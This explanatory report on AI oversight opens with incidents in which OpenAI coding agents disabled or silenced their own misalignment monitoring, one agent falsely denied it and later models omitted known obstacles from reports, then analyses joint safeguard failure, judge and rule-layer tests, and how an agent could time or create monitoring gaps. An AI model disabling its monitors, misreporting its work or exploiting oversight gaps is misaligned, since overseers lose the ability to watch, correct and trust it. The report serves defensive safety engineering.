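An agent could escape review in the first of these ways without doing anything wrong, while the two settings effectively let whoever sends the request turn review off. The exercise was a pilot, and OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential. The reviewers examined the system as it stood until 21 July, before the company expanded it. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. METR first announced that all of them were fixed, then corrected this a week later.

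On 29 October OpenAI described the expanded system, which covers all of its internal coding traffic. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a model now reviews this traffic at the end of every turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The wider coverage deals with the unreviewed traffic, and the timed checks would stop reviews from being postponed indefinitely.

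Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for everything it monitors. Only alerts from frontier model training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from most other traffic are limited to working hours, and pages for internal coding traffic are off. The monitor for that traffic runs and saves its findings but pages nobody, which is close to the state that the agent created on 3 October. In this case, the people responsible know that pages are off and can arrange to read the findings, but they still have to read them.

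### Explanations for the agents' conduct

OpenAI is considering two explanations for what the agents did in October. One is that the models pursued their assigned tasks too stubbornly and did not understand why monitoring mattered. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling this "benign" over-persistence. The other, more worrying explanation is that the models tend to evade misalignment monitoring in particular and look for reasons to justify doing so. OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

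Some details favour the harmless explanation. Each agent had an instruction that, read very literally, conflicted with the monitoring. The agent that silenced the alerts had first decided to keep them, and it left the monitor running and the findings where staff could read them. An agent trying to hide would have done better to stop the monitor from saving anything.

But OpenAI says that both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, and both interpreted an ambiguous instruction in the way that meant less of it. Astra did this despite an explicit warning. Over-literal obedience also does not easily explain Astra's false denial. Perhaps Astra was being literal there too, since code that nobody has deployed yet contains no "running" monitor. Or it may have a broader habit of leaving awkward facts out of its reports. OpenAI's later models do have such a habit. *GPT-6.2 Astra and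 Sol*, published by thezvi in November 2026, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

Two cases cannot settle the question, especially since OpenAI disclosed them because the agents had weakened the monitoring. Nobody has published how often agents face a similar conflict and leave the monitor alone. In September, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging about Astra's general conduct, but the figure combines many kinds of misbehaviour and does not show how often either model disabled a monitor.

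OpenAI plans three kinds of test. Paired evaluations compare an agent's behaviour on two versions of a task that differ in one respect. For example, the reference program might lack a misalignment monitor in one version and an ordinary usage counter in the other. If agents delete the counter as readily as the monitor, they are probably copying the reference program too faithfully. OpenAI also wants to restart the agents many times from the same point to see whether they usually make the same decision. Finally, it will examine the models' internal activity for signs of motives that don't appear in their written reasoning.

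The written reasoning is becoming less useful for this purpose. Fortune reports that OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than before. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. So even if the October agents' reasoning reads like honest confusion, that is weaker evidence that they were confused than it would have been with an older model.

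The right fix depends on why the agents acted as they did. If they misunderstood, clearer instructions and better training should make such cases rare. But an agent with a tendency to evade monitoring would probably find another way when a reviewer blocked its first attempt. OpenAI has updated its automatic reviewer to block that kind of attempt.

### Disablement with and without permission

In July, OpenAI's staff decided to run the evaluation without the classifiers. In October, agents disabled components they had no permission to modify. The authorised decision in July did far more harm, and OpenAI took longer to discover its consequences.

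This is partly because the July decision applied to a whole evaluation with many agents, whereas each October case affected one piece of software. The July gap was also harder to question because it had been permitted. Staff knew that the classifiers were off and had a good reason for it, and OpenAI's account does not mention anyone checking which other safeguards the run lacked. In October there was no good reason for a monitor to be missing, so its absence was plainly a fault once somebody noticed it.

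Incident rules can miss lapses in oversight that people authorised. On 16 October three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary guidance for incidents in training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA reports that their definition of a control incident requires agents to take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's controls. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition, but the decision to run the test without a reasoning monitor does not, because no agent made it. Even the October cases are debatable, since both agents wrote that their instructions allowed what they did.

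OpenAI concludes that each security aim needs several overlapping, independent controls, and that gaps often come from a combination of seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. The gaps in July had built up similarly. One choice removed the classifiers and another kept the reasoning monitors on other work, while the product safeguards had never covered internal tests. Each choice could look reasonable to someone who assumed that the remaining safeguards were in place.

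## What probability theory says about joint loss

When one safeguard is off, whether a company can safely rely on the others depends on how often several are off at once. Shared causes of outages can matter far more than how reliable each safeguard is.

### The multiplication rule

Suppose a company runs two monitors, and each is out for 2% of the year, or about 175 hours. The chance that both are out at a given moment is the chance that the first is out, multiplied by the chance that the second is out when the first is. If the outages are independent, meaning that the second monitor is no more or less likely to be out when the first is, the second chance is also 2%. Both monitors are then out for 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the year, or about 3.5 hours.

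If whatever stops one monitor always stops the other, the chance that the second is down when the first is down is 100%, and both are out for the full 175 hours. Each monitor still works 98% of the time, so its own record looks the same, but the company has fifty times as many unwatched hours as it would if the monitors failed independently.

Two monitors can be down at the same time less often than they would be if their outages were independent. A bypass lock, for example, prevents engineers from taking one monitor down for planned work while the other is out, so their planned outages never overlap.

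A yearly average also gives little idea of a typical year. Suppose each monitor has one outage a year, which nobody notices for a week. If the outages are independent, they overlap in only about one year in 25, but when they do, the overlap averages more than three and a half days.

### The beta-factor model

Most real systems lie somewhere between independence and complete dependence. The beta-factor model treats a fixed fraction of each component's outages, beta, as shared with all its partners and the rest as its own. With a beta factor of 10%, each monitor's 2% consists of 0.2% from shared causes and 1.8% from causes of its own. Both monitors are out when a shared cause strikes or when two separate outages happen to coincide:

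0.1 × 0.02 + (0.9 × 0.02)² = 0.002 + 0.000324 = 0.002324

That is about 20 hours a year, and shared causes account for 17.5 of them. Eliminating every separate outage would still leave those 17.5 hours. A third monitor with the same beta factor would only reduce the total from 20.4 hours to 17.6. If all the outages were independent, it would reduce the total from 3.5 hours to about four minutes.

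The result for three monitors is somewhat too pessimistic, because the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for risk analysts notes that the model leaves out shared failures that disable only some of the components. The commission's own plant models use separate fractions for failures of two components, three components and so on. According to the handbook, the beta factor is still useful where data on shared failures are scarce, as seems to be the case at AI companies.

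### Where beta values come from

The 10% in the example is only an illustration. For nuclear plants, analysts read failure reports, decide which failures had a single shared cause, and calculate their share of all failure events. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives an average share of about 2% for two redundant components, based on records from 1997 to 2015. Records from 1991 to 2005 gave 4%. The share is much higher for some equipment, such as the screens that keep debris out of a plant's water intake, where it is 15% for clogging in extreme conditions.

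| Shared fraction | Where the value comes from | Hours a year with both monitors out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Independent outages | 3.5 |
| 2% | Average for two nuclear components, 1997–2015 | 7 |
| 4% | Average for two nuclear components, 1991–2005 | 10 |
| 10% | Illustration | 20 |
| 15% | Intake screens in extreme conditions | 29 |
| 100% | Outages always shared | 175 |

Even the 2% is very uncertain. Ma and Kvarfordt's distribution for it implies roughly a one in twenty chance that the true figure is above 8%. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the shared fraction is two to three times higher for environmental causes than for failures in general, and slightly lower for human error. It also reports that recorded common-cause failures fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to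 about 3 a year in 2017–2020, which leaves analysts with less data.

A more basic problem is that these figures describe breakdowns. Since an update covering data to 2015, the estimates have excluded equipment that was out for maintenance or because of the state of another component, on the grounds that the equipment itself had not failed. A monitor that an engineer has switched off for a repair has not failed either, so an AI company cannot simply use a nuclear beta factor for disablement. It would have to record its own outages, including planned ones, and count how many had a shared cause. That could take years, because with ten outages a year and a true shared fraction of 2%, it would see one shared outage every five years on average.

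The nuclear records give some idea of what kind of separation helps. Components with different designs can still share a weak part, as at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 1998, where the packing failed on both electric and steam-driven emergency pumps. Separation between reactors may work better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook describes a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021, of which only about 10% involved similar components in different reactors. But staff had filed the records reactor by reactor, so the review may have missed some cases.

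### Authority as a cause

A beta factor is useful for shared causes that nobody can list in advance, but a company can look up which credentials have power over several monitors. Ma and colleagues make a similar distinction for digital control systems in nuclear plants. They want analysts to model the connection explicitly if the failure of one such system would cause several others to fail.

For authority, this means listing the components that each credential or software pipeline can disable. The cover number is the smallest number of credentials or pipelines that together can disable every component, and so the fewest someone would need to cause a joint loss.

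The overnight coding agent had an action classifier (A), a reasoning monitor (B) and a log alert (C). Suppose the deployment pipeline can disable {A,B} and the cloud account can disable {B,C}. Neither set contains all three components, but together they do, so the cover number is 2. If the company then gives one administrator the ability to disable all three, the cover number falls to 1. Limits on the pipeline and the cloud account don't protect against someone who has the administrator's credential.

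The company has to work this out separately for each kind of failure. Only the reasoning monitor guards against weakened tests, and either the pipeline or the cloud account can switch it off, so for that failure the cover number was 1 from the start. If the same engineer holds both credentials, one person can still cause the joint loss. A credential that can reset other passwords should count as having all the power those passwords give. For very large systems the smallest cover can be hard to compute, but with a dozen credentials a computer can try all 4,096 combinations almost instantly.

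Engineers in hazardous industries do something similar with fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. A minimal cut set is a combination that is enough to cause the accident, but only if every event in it happens. When the events are misuses of credentials, the cover number is the size of the smallest minimal cut set. In the example, the pipeline and the cloud account form one minimal cut set, and the administrator's credential forms another by itself.

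Engineers can also attach probabilities to the events in a fault tree. Suppose each credential has a 1% chance of misuse in a given year. If the misuses are independent, the chance that someone misuses both the pipeline and the cloud account in the same year is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for the administrator's credential. But the misuses may not be independent, for example because an engineer keeps both keys in one password store. If 10% of each key's misuses come from a shared cause that exposes both (a beta factor of 10%), the joint chance rises to about 1 in 900.

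Distributed computing, the study of how groups of computers can work together reliably, has a way to plan for joint failures without using probabilities. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) studies how servers can keep data available and consistent when some of them fail in arbitrary ways, which may include giving false answers. It describes the possible failures with a fail-prone system, which is a list of sets of servers such that at least one set contains every faulty server. The designer has to assume that the list is right, but not that failures are independent or equally likely. A company could make a similar list of the sets of credentials it might lose control of. If it expects to lose control of at most one credential, it needs a cover number of at least 2.

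Servers usually need a larger margin because the healthy ones have to reach agreement despite false answers. A common design uses 3f + 1 servers to tolerate f faulty ones, so no three fail-prone sets can together contain every server, and the cover number is at least 4. Oversight can work with a single surviving monitor, provided that somebody acts on its alarm. If staff dismiss that alarm because two compromised monitors report that all is well, the company has the same problem as the servers and needs a similar margin.

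### When more redundancy reduces safety

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear plants hurried to add security guards, and experts urged Congress to require even more. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued that extra guards could make the plants less secure. Extra guards can introduce a common cause of failure, for instance if one of the guards is a traitor. People may make less effort when they think somebody else is keeping watch, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers may also take bigger risks because of the extra protection, which he calls overcompensation.

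The monitor example gives a rough test of when each of these would outweigh the benefit. With a beta factor of 10%, a third monitor reduces the unwatched time by 2.8 hours a year, but it also brings new software, credentials and connections. If these create a fault that disables all three monitors for more than 2.8 hours a year, the company would have been better off with two. The engineers at Salem introduced a fault of this kind when they added a circuit to protect three pumps from running dry. A second monitor reduces the unwatched time from 175 hours a year to 20, so a new shared fault would have to disable both monitors for 155 hours a year to cancel out that benefit.

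Shirking is mainly a problem with human reviewers. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80% of dangerous actions. Two reviewers who work independently and just as hard would catch 96%. But if each relies on the other and catches fewer than about 55%, the pair does worse than the single reviewer. A classifier doesn't put in less effort when there is a second monitor, although the engineers who tune it might accept more misses if they know that another monitor comes after it.

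A company overcompensates for an added monitor if it runs so many more risky tasks that more of them go unwatched than before. A second monitor cuts the unwatched hours to less than an eighth, so the company would have to run more than eight times as many risky tasks to overcompensate. A third monitor cuts the remaining unwatched hours by much less, so an increase of 16% is enough.

So Sagan's argument is weak against a first backup and much stronger against a third or fourth component that shares causes with the others. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn says the argument proves only that plants need to think carefully about the number of guards, as Sagan acknowledges. He says more guards might still bring a substantial benefit, but he also adds further possible harms, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team, and cites interviews suggesting that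 such harms had occurred at some plants.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common causes. A simulation can show that such a mechanism could make a system worse, but the strength of the effect at a real plant or company has to be observed.

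### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

It is fairly easy to find out that two monitors use the same password. It is harder to say what two methods of making a model safe have in common. Dung and Mai tried to do this for seven techniques for training or designing AI systems. They asked which of seven conditions could defeat each technique:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety, including any loss of performance.
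- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be hardly easier than doing it.
- Models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
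|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI model rates the outputs, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter concepts in the model's internal activity | 2 |
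| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains them on the combined result | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fit easily into current training methods, but they share five of the seven conditions. Any one of those five could defeat all three techniques, much as one administrator's credential can disable three monitors. The cover number for all seven techniques is 2. Dangerous generalisation could defeat every technique except Scientist AI, which developers might refuse to use because it would probably be less capable.

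Dung and Mai think debate and representation engineering might work well together. In their table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. They recommend research on whether developers can combine the two, and note that it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

The two researchers based the analysis on their reading of the literature, not on measurements, and call it exploratory. They count a condition as a weakness if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques with the same weakness may not always fail together. Some of their judgements are also unsettled. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

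Dung and Mai deliberately leave out monitoring, but a company could draw up the same kind of table for its oversight components. The conditions might include reasoning that no longer reveals a model's intentions, or a data feed that stops. Such a table would show where to expect shared failures, but finding out how often they occur requires experiments, which researchers have begun to run on monitors.

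### An agent that looks for the gap

The calculations count all unwatched hours as equally dangerous, but some may be more dangerous than others. Engineers often take monitors down during migrations and releases, when an agent may also have unusual permissions.

The calculations also assume that outages are unrelated to what the agent is doing. With a beta factor of 10%, an agent that does something dangerous at a random moment has a 0.23% chance of doing it while both monitors are out. But an agent that can see the state of the monitors and is willing to wait can act during one of the 20 hours when both are out. Its chance of acting unwatched is the chance that the outages overlap at least once while it waits, which approaches certainty the longer it can wait.

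The agent may need only one monitor to fail on its own. Exactly one is out for about 310 hours a year, perhaps for an ordinary repair, and during that time the agent just has to disable the other. The agent then creates the dependence between the two outages itself, so the company could not have worked out the right beta factor from any record of past outages.

Neither agent in OpenAI's October cases is known to have checked whether other safeguards were down. But a company that wants protection against an agent or intruder who would check cannot rely on joint losses being rare. The cover number is more useful here because it is the number of credentials an attacker needs, however unlikely the combination would be by accident.

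But the cover number is reliable only if the list behind it is complete. The shared relay at Indian Point would have been missing from any such list for years. The count also treats every credential as a separate obstacle, but an attacker can use one to get the next. If the deployment pipeline's settings file contains the password to the cloud account, an attacker can get both with one theft, even though the cover number is 2.

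## Experiments on whether separate checks fail separately

In the 1980s, researchers began using ordinary computer programs to test whether redundant components fail independently. In 2026, one of those researchers tested the rules and language models that check an agent's actions. These experiments count what working components miss, so they do not measure how often components are disabled together.

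### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is a way to protect a system from programmers' mistakes. Several people write the same program separately, and the system runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. Three versions give a correct majority unless at least two fail on the same input. The predicted gain in reliability assumes the versions fail independently.

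Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor in a hypothetical missile defence system. The decision depended on 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

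Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version because a common set might have filtered out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

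The students had made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle could also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined were made by students from both universities, so they did not come from one university's teaching.

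Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Another possibility was that testing removes a programmer's unusual mistakes and leaves the common, subtle ones. Testing may have the same effect on monitors, since a company that tests a new monitor on familiar attacks will mostly fix the weaknesses that are easy to find.

Redundancy still reduced failures. On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a group of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on about one in a million.

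### Criticism and reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that such a small program could not be designed in many different ways. Their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, had produced six programs with very few identical faults.

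Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics were wrong to count identical faults. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so a low number of identical faults doesn't show that failures are independent. The Los Angeles team had not published a test of independence. It had also given its programmers a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, so their programs had less room to differ than those written from the short specification in the 1986 experiment.

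The best evidence in the reply is another experiment, in which a NASA-led group tested 20 programs written at four universities with a method close to the one the critics recommended. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part. This group also found that failures were not independent.

The objection to using students is harder to dismiss, and Knight and Leveson agreed that professionals might produce different results. But they doubted that professionals would necessarily share fewer failures, and pointed to a participant with more than ten years' experience whose program failed together with one written by a student with no experience. They also stressed that they had claimed only that independence failed for one program. They concluded that engineers should not rely on calculations that assume independence, but that N-version programming could still be useful.

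In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that no experiment can justify assuming that software versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires. If two versions each fail on one in a million inputs, independence predicts both to fail on the same input once in a trillion, and nobody can run enough tests to check that.

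### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions from the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test and were then run on a million random inputs.

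More than half of the 48 versions never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Shape of Code recounted the results for each language and got slightly different numbers, but reached the same conclusion.

Using different products and languages gave less protection than one might expect. In 158 pairs of versions from different agent products, both versions failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large if the points form a long, flat triangle.

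Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. That fits a few of the faults, but the circle mistake looks like an ordinary geometry error. Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity caused the shared faults in their experiment either.

Majority voting again reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single versions to 131 for groups of three. However, more than half of the single versions' failures came from one bad program, which any two good ones can outvote. Voting did not help when two of the three versions contained the same circle mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

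The experiment, reported in a preprint, covers one small programming task, with one version for each combination of product, model and language. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) relies on it for the direction of the effect but not its size, which seems sensible. Oversight also differs from voting, because a dangerous action gets through only if every component misses it. Evidence about whether that happens has to come from tests of the components themselves.

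### Rules and judges for agent actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) reports a test of five components that check an agent's action before it runs. The test used 1,119 previously labeled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One component was a rule layer, a set of 174 text patterns that flag suspicious commands. The other four were judges, language models that decide whether a proposed action is acceptable. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

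The judges saw each action but not its human-written description, because the description often named the threat. Every component could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review. In the main results below, both a block and a referral to a human count as a catch.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Observed joint misses | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
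|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) | 1.32 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) | 2.06 |

Both judges missed the same action almost five times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The rule layer and Opus missed the same action at very close to the rate expected from independent errors, although the rule layer alone was less accurate than either judge.

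The last column uses a measure that Yang introduces, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. It is the number of independent components that would produce the observed joint miss rate, if each had the pair's typical miss rate. The typical rate, g, is the geometric mean of the individual rates, which for two components is the square root of their product:

layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

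Both judges have a miss rate of 10.5%, so g is 0.105. Two independent judges with that rate would both miss 1.1% of the actions, but these two both missed 5.2%. They were therefore equivalent to ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = 1.32 independent judges, which means the second judge added about a third of what an independent one would have added.

For the rule layer and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 2.06. A value slightly above 2 means the pair missed slightly fewer actions together than they would have if their misses were independent, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval is 1.72 to 2.48, compared with 1.16 to 1.49 for the two judges.

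The other pairs followed the same pattern. Any two of the four judges were worth between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, while the rule layer paired with any one judge was worth between 1.80 and 2.13. A judge from a third company, DeepSeek, did not do much better when paired with the others. Ghanem suggests this may be because models from different companies learned from much of the same public data. Buying the second judge from another vendor is therefore a weak way to get an independent check.

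A component's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to its value in a group. Yang added components to groups of three judges, this time counting only outright blocks as catches. The rule layer caught 17 to 28 actions that the three judges had missed, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself, still caught two or three that each group had missed.

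### Weaker results on unfamiliar actions

Most of the actions came from the project that developed the rule layer, and the developers had added rules when some of those actions exposed a gap. On a separate collection of 87 dangerous actions involving cloud services and similar systems, the rule layer missed 53%. A component that misses half of the dangerous actions, even if it fails independently of the other component, lets through about half of the dangerous actions that the other component misses.

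The number of layers is also harder to interpret when one component is much weaker than the other. If the weaker component misses everything the stronger one misses, it adds nothing, yet the formula gives a value above 1. On the cloud collection, this minimum was between 1.54 and 1.73 for pairs that included the rule layer. The measured values for those pairs, 1.75 to 2.05, were not much higher, and 87 actions were too few to distinguish them reliably from pairs of judges.

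Yang then tested the components on 558 risky commands collected by another research team, and each component missed most of them. On a scale where 0 means complete dependence and 1 means independence, the rule layer paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the original actions. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Combining the rule layer with a judge was still better than combining two judges, but the rule layer and the judge were far from independent.

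Even on the original data, Yang does not claim to have proved that the rule layer and the judges are independent. The formal tests meant to establish this failed, mainly because the data contained too few joint misses to rule out a moderate connection.

The test had no attacker trying to get past the components. Someone who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, and then only has to fool the judge. The seven actions that both the rule layer and Opus missed are a small share of the test, but an attacker could send only actions of that kind.

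### Difficulty or a shared weakness

Two judges may miss the same actions because they share a weakness, perhaps from similar training, or simply because some actions are hard to recognise as dangerous. Suppose a fifth of dangerous actions are so hard to recognise that each judge misses half of them, and each judge misses only 0.6% of the rest, for a total of about 10.5%. Even if the judges' errors are independent within each group, both will miss about 5% of all dangerous actions (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), almost exactly what Yang observed. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for computer programs in 1985.

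Yang tried to separate difficulty from shared weakness as explanations by using the other components' errors to score how hard each action was. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which components supplied the scores and what counted as a miss. The scores may measure difficulty badly, so the remainder is not evidence of a shared weakness. A test of one suspected weakness, commands in encoded or indirect form, found no support for it. If anything, two judges missed these commands together less often than other commands, but the test involved very few joint misses.

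The explanation affects which component a company should choose next. If the judges share a weakness from training, a model trained differently might help. If the actions are hard to judge from their text, the company may need a component with different information, such as the agent's reasoning or a record of what the command changed.

### When a referral to a human counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, far more than any other component did. Yang had no human reviewers in the experiment, so nobody knows how many of those actions a person would have stopped. The way these referrals are counted changed five of the results:

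| Result | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation between GPT-5.5's misses and those of other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Dangerous actions GPT-5.5 adds to the other three judges' catches | 21 | 13 |
| Layers for pairs of judges that include GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which a rule layer and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

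Yang describes all five conclusions as reversed. That description fits the first row well, since GPT-5.5 goes from by far the most accurate judge to an ordinary one, but it is too strong for the fourth, where an apparent advantage only shrinks.

Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, human reviewers would have stopped about six of GPT-5.5's 47 referrals, and it would be more accurate to count referrals as misses than as catches. Reviewers might do better in practice, because a referral warns them that something may be wrong. A company can measure how well its reviewers do by sending them some known dangerous actions through the same channel.

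### A judge replaced without notice

Yang found that one component was partly absent. Yang sent the actions to Claude Opus 5 in 112 batches, most containing ten actions. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of those batches instead. Twelve of these replacements followed a visible refusal, and two more left some trace in the transcript. In the other 36, the only sign was a field in each call's record naming the model that had answered.

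The replacement, an older model, judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud collection but only 32% of those in the collection that the developers had used to tune their rules. Yang does not know why the shares differ. The original plan was to analyse only the batches from the version that answered most often, but that would have discarded half of the dangerous actions, so Yang kept them all and reported the change.

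A capable model still judged every action, and the rule layer's misses showed no clear connection with those of either version, so oversight was not completely disabled. But the judge Yang had chosen was unavailable for almost half of the batches, and checking only that verdicts were still arriving would not have revealed this. A status display would have to show which model was answering.

Another version of a model can behave very differently. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. The older model also raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for the newer one. Some of the difference may come from how Yang delivered the actions in the two runs. Still, a company that tested one version and unknowingly used the other could misjudge both its miss rate and its false alarm rate. If a provider replaced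 two different judges with the same model, the company could also lose whatever diversity it had.

In the later run, Yang requested an exact version on every call and always received it. Ghanem recommends measuring independence again after every model change, which a company can do only if it knows the model has changed. Yang could not check GPT-5.5 for replacements because the records for that judge did not show which model had answered.

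A judge can also fail to answer. When Yang tested the other team's risky commands, a filter on the provider's platform blocked every response from Claude Haiku in four batches, 40 commands in total. The filter presumably reacted to the dangerous material. If so, a judge may be most likely to fail to answer when an agent proposes something dangerous, which makes it more important that the software fails closed.

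### What shared misses can reveal about disablement

How often two checks miss the same action doesn't show how likely they are to be disabled together. The rule layer and Opus rarely missed the same action, but one settings file could still control both. Two judges with nearly identical blind spots might run on separate accounts and servers under different administrators, and never be out at the same time. A company therefore can't use the number of multiplication-equivalent layers as a beta factor, or as evidence that nobody can disable two components together.

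To estimate how many dangerous actions get through, a company needs to know how often the checks miss them while working and how often the checks are off together. The rule layer and the Opus judge together missed 1.3% of dangerous actions while both were working. If one shared switch left both off 1% of the time, about 2.2% would get through. Fixing the switch could then help more than a long effort to improve the judge.

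Miss data can also show how much protection remains when one component is out. Haiku and Opus together missed 29 dangerous actions, and each alone missed 59, so losing either one roughly doubles the misses. The rule layer and Opus together missed 7, which rises to 59 without the rule layer and 75 without Opus. The rule layer and Opus are the more independent pair and give better protection together, but losing either one increases misses by a larger factor.

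The difference is larger for the full set of five components. With only outright blocks counted as catches, Yang's figures imply the following:

| Components working | Dangerous actions missed, out of 560 |
|---|---|
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 |
| Rule layer and any three judges | 2 to 4 |
| Four judges, no rule layer | 19 |

Four of the five components are working in both of the last two rows. On these actions, a company could take one judge out for repair with little added risk, but it would have good reason to pause the agent while the rule layer was down. The company would need to repeat the measurement on its own agents' actions before relying on these results, because the rule layer did much worse on unfamiliar actions.

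## Status displays and outage rules

Before switching off one safeguard, an engineer needs to know whether its backups are working. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission issued Regulatory Guide 1.47 on how nuclear plants should display this. Its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), later revised the guide. Plants also have rules that limit how long a train of safety equipment may be out of service and specify what staff must do if its backup is out too.

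### Bypass indication in nuclear control rooms

The engineering standard IEEE 279 requires an indication in the control room when staff bypass or deliberately disable a redundant part of a safety system. Regulatory Guide 1.47 explains how to provide one. The guide is advisory. The NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2010), which announced a revised version, describes it as one method that the agency's staff accept, although *The Design Of A Bypassed And Inoperable Status Monitoring System* (Bagchi, Gupta and Mandava, 1985) describes it as a requirement for every plant.

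Under the guide, the indication should be automatic, so that operators see a bypass even if nobody remembers to report it. Bypasses expected no more than once a year are exempt, but weekly and monthly tests are too frequent to qualify.

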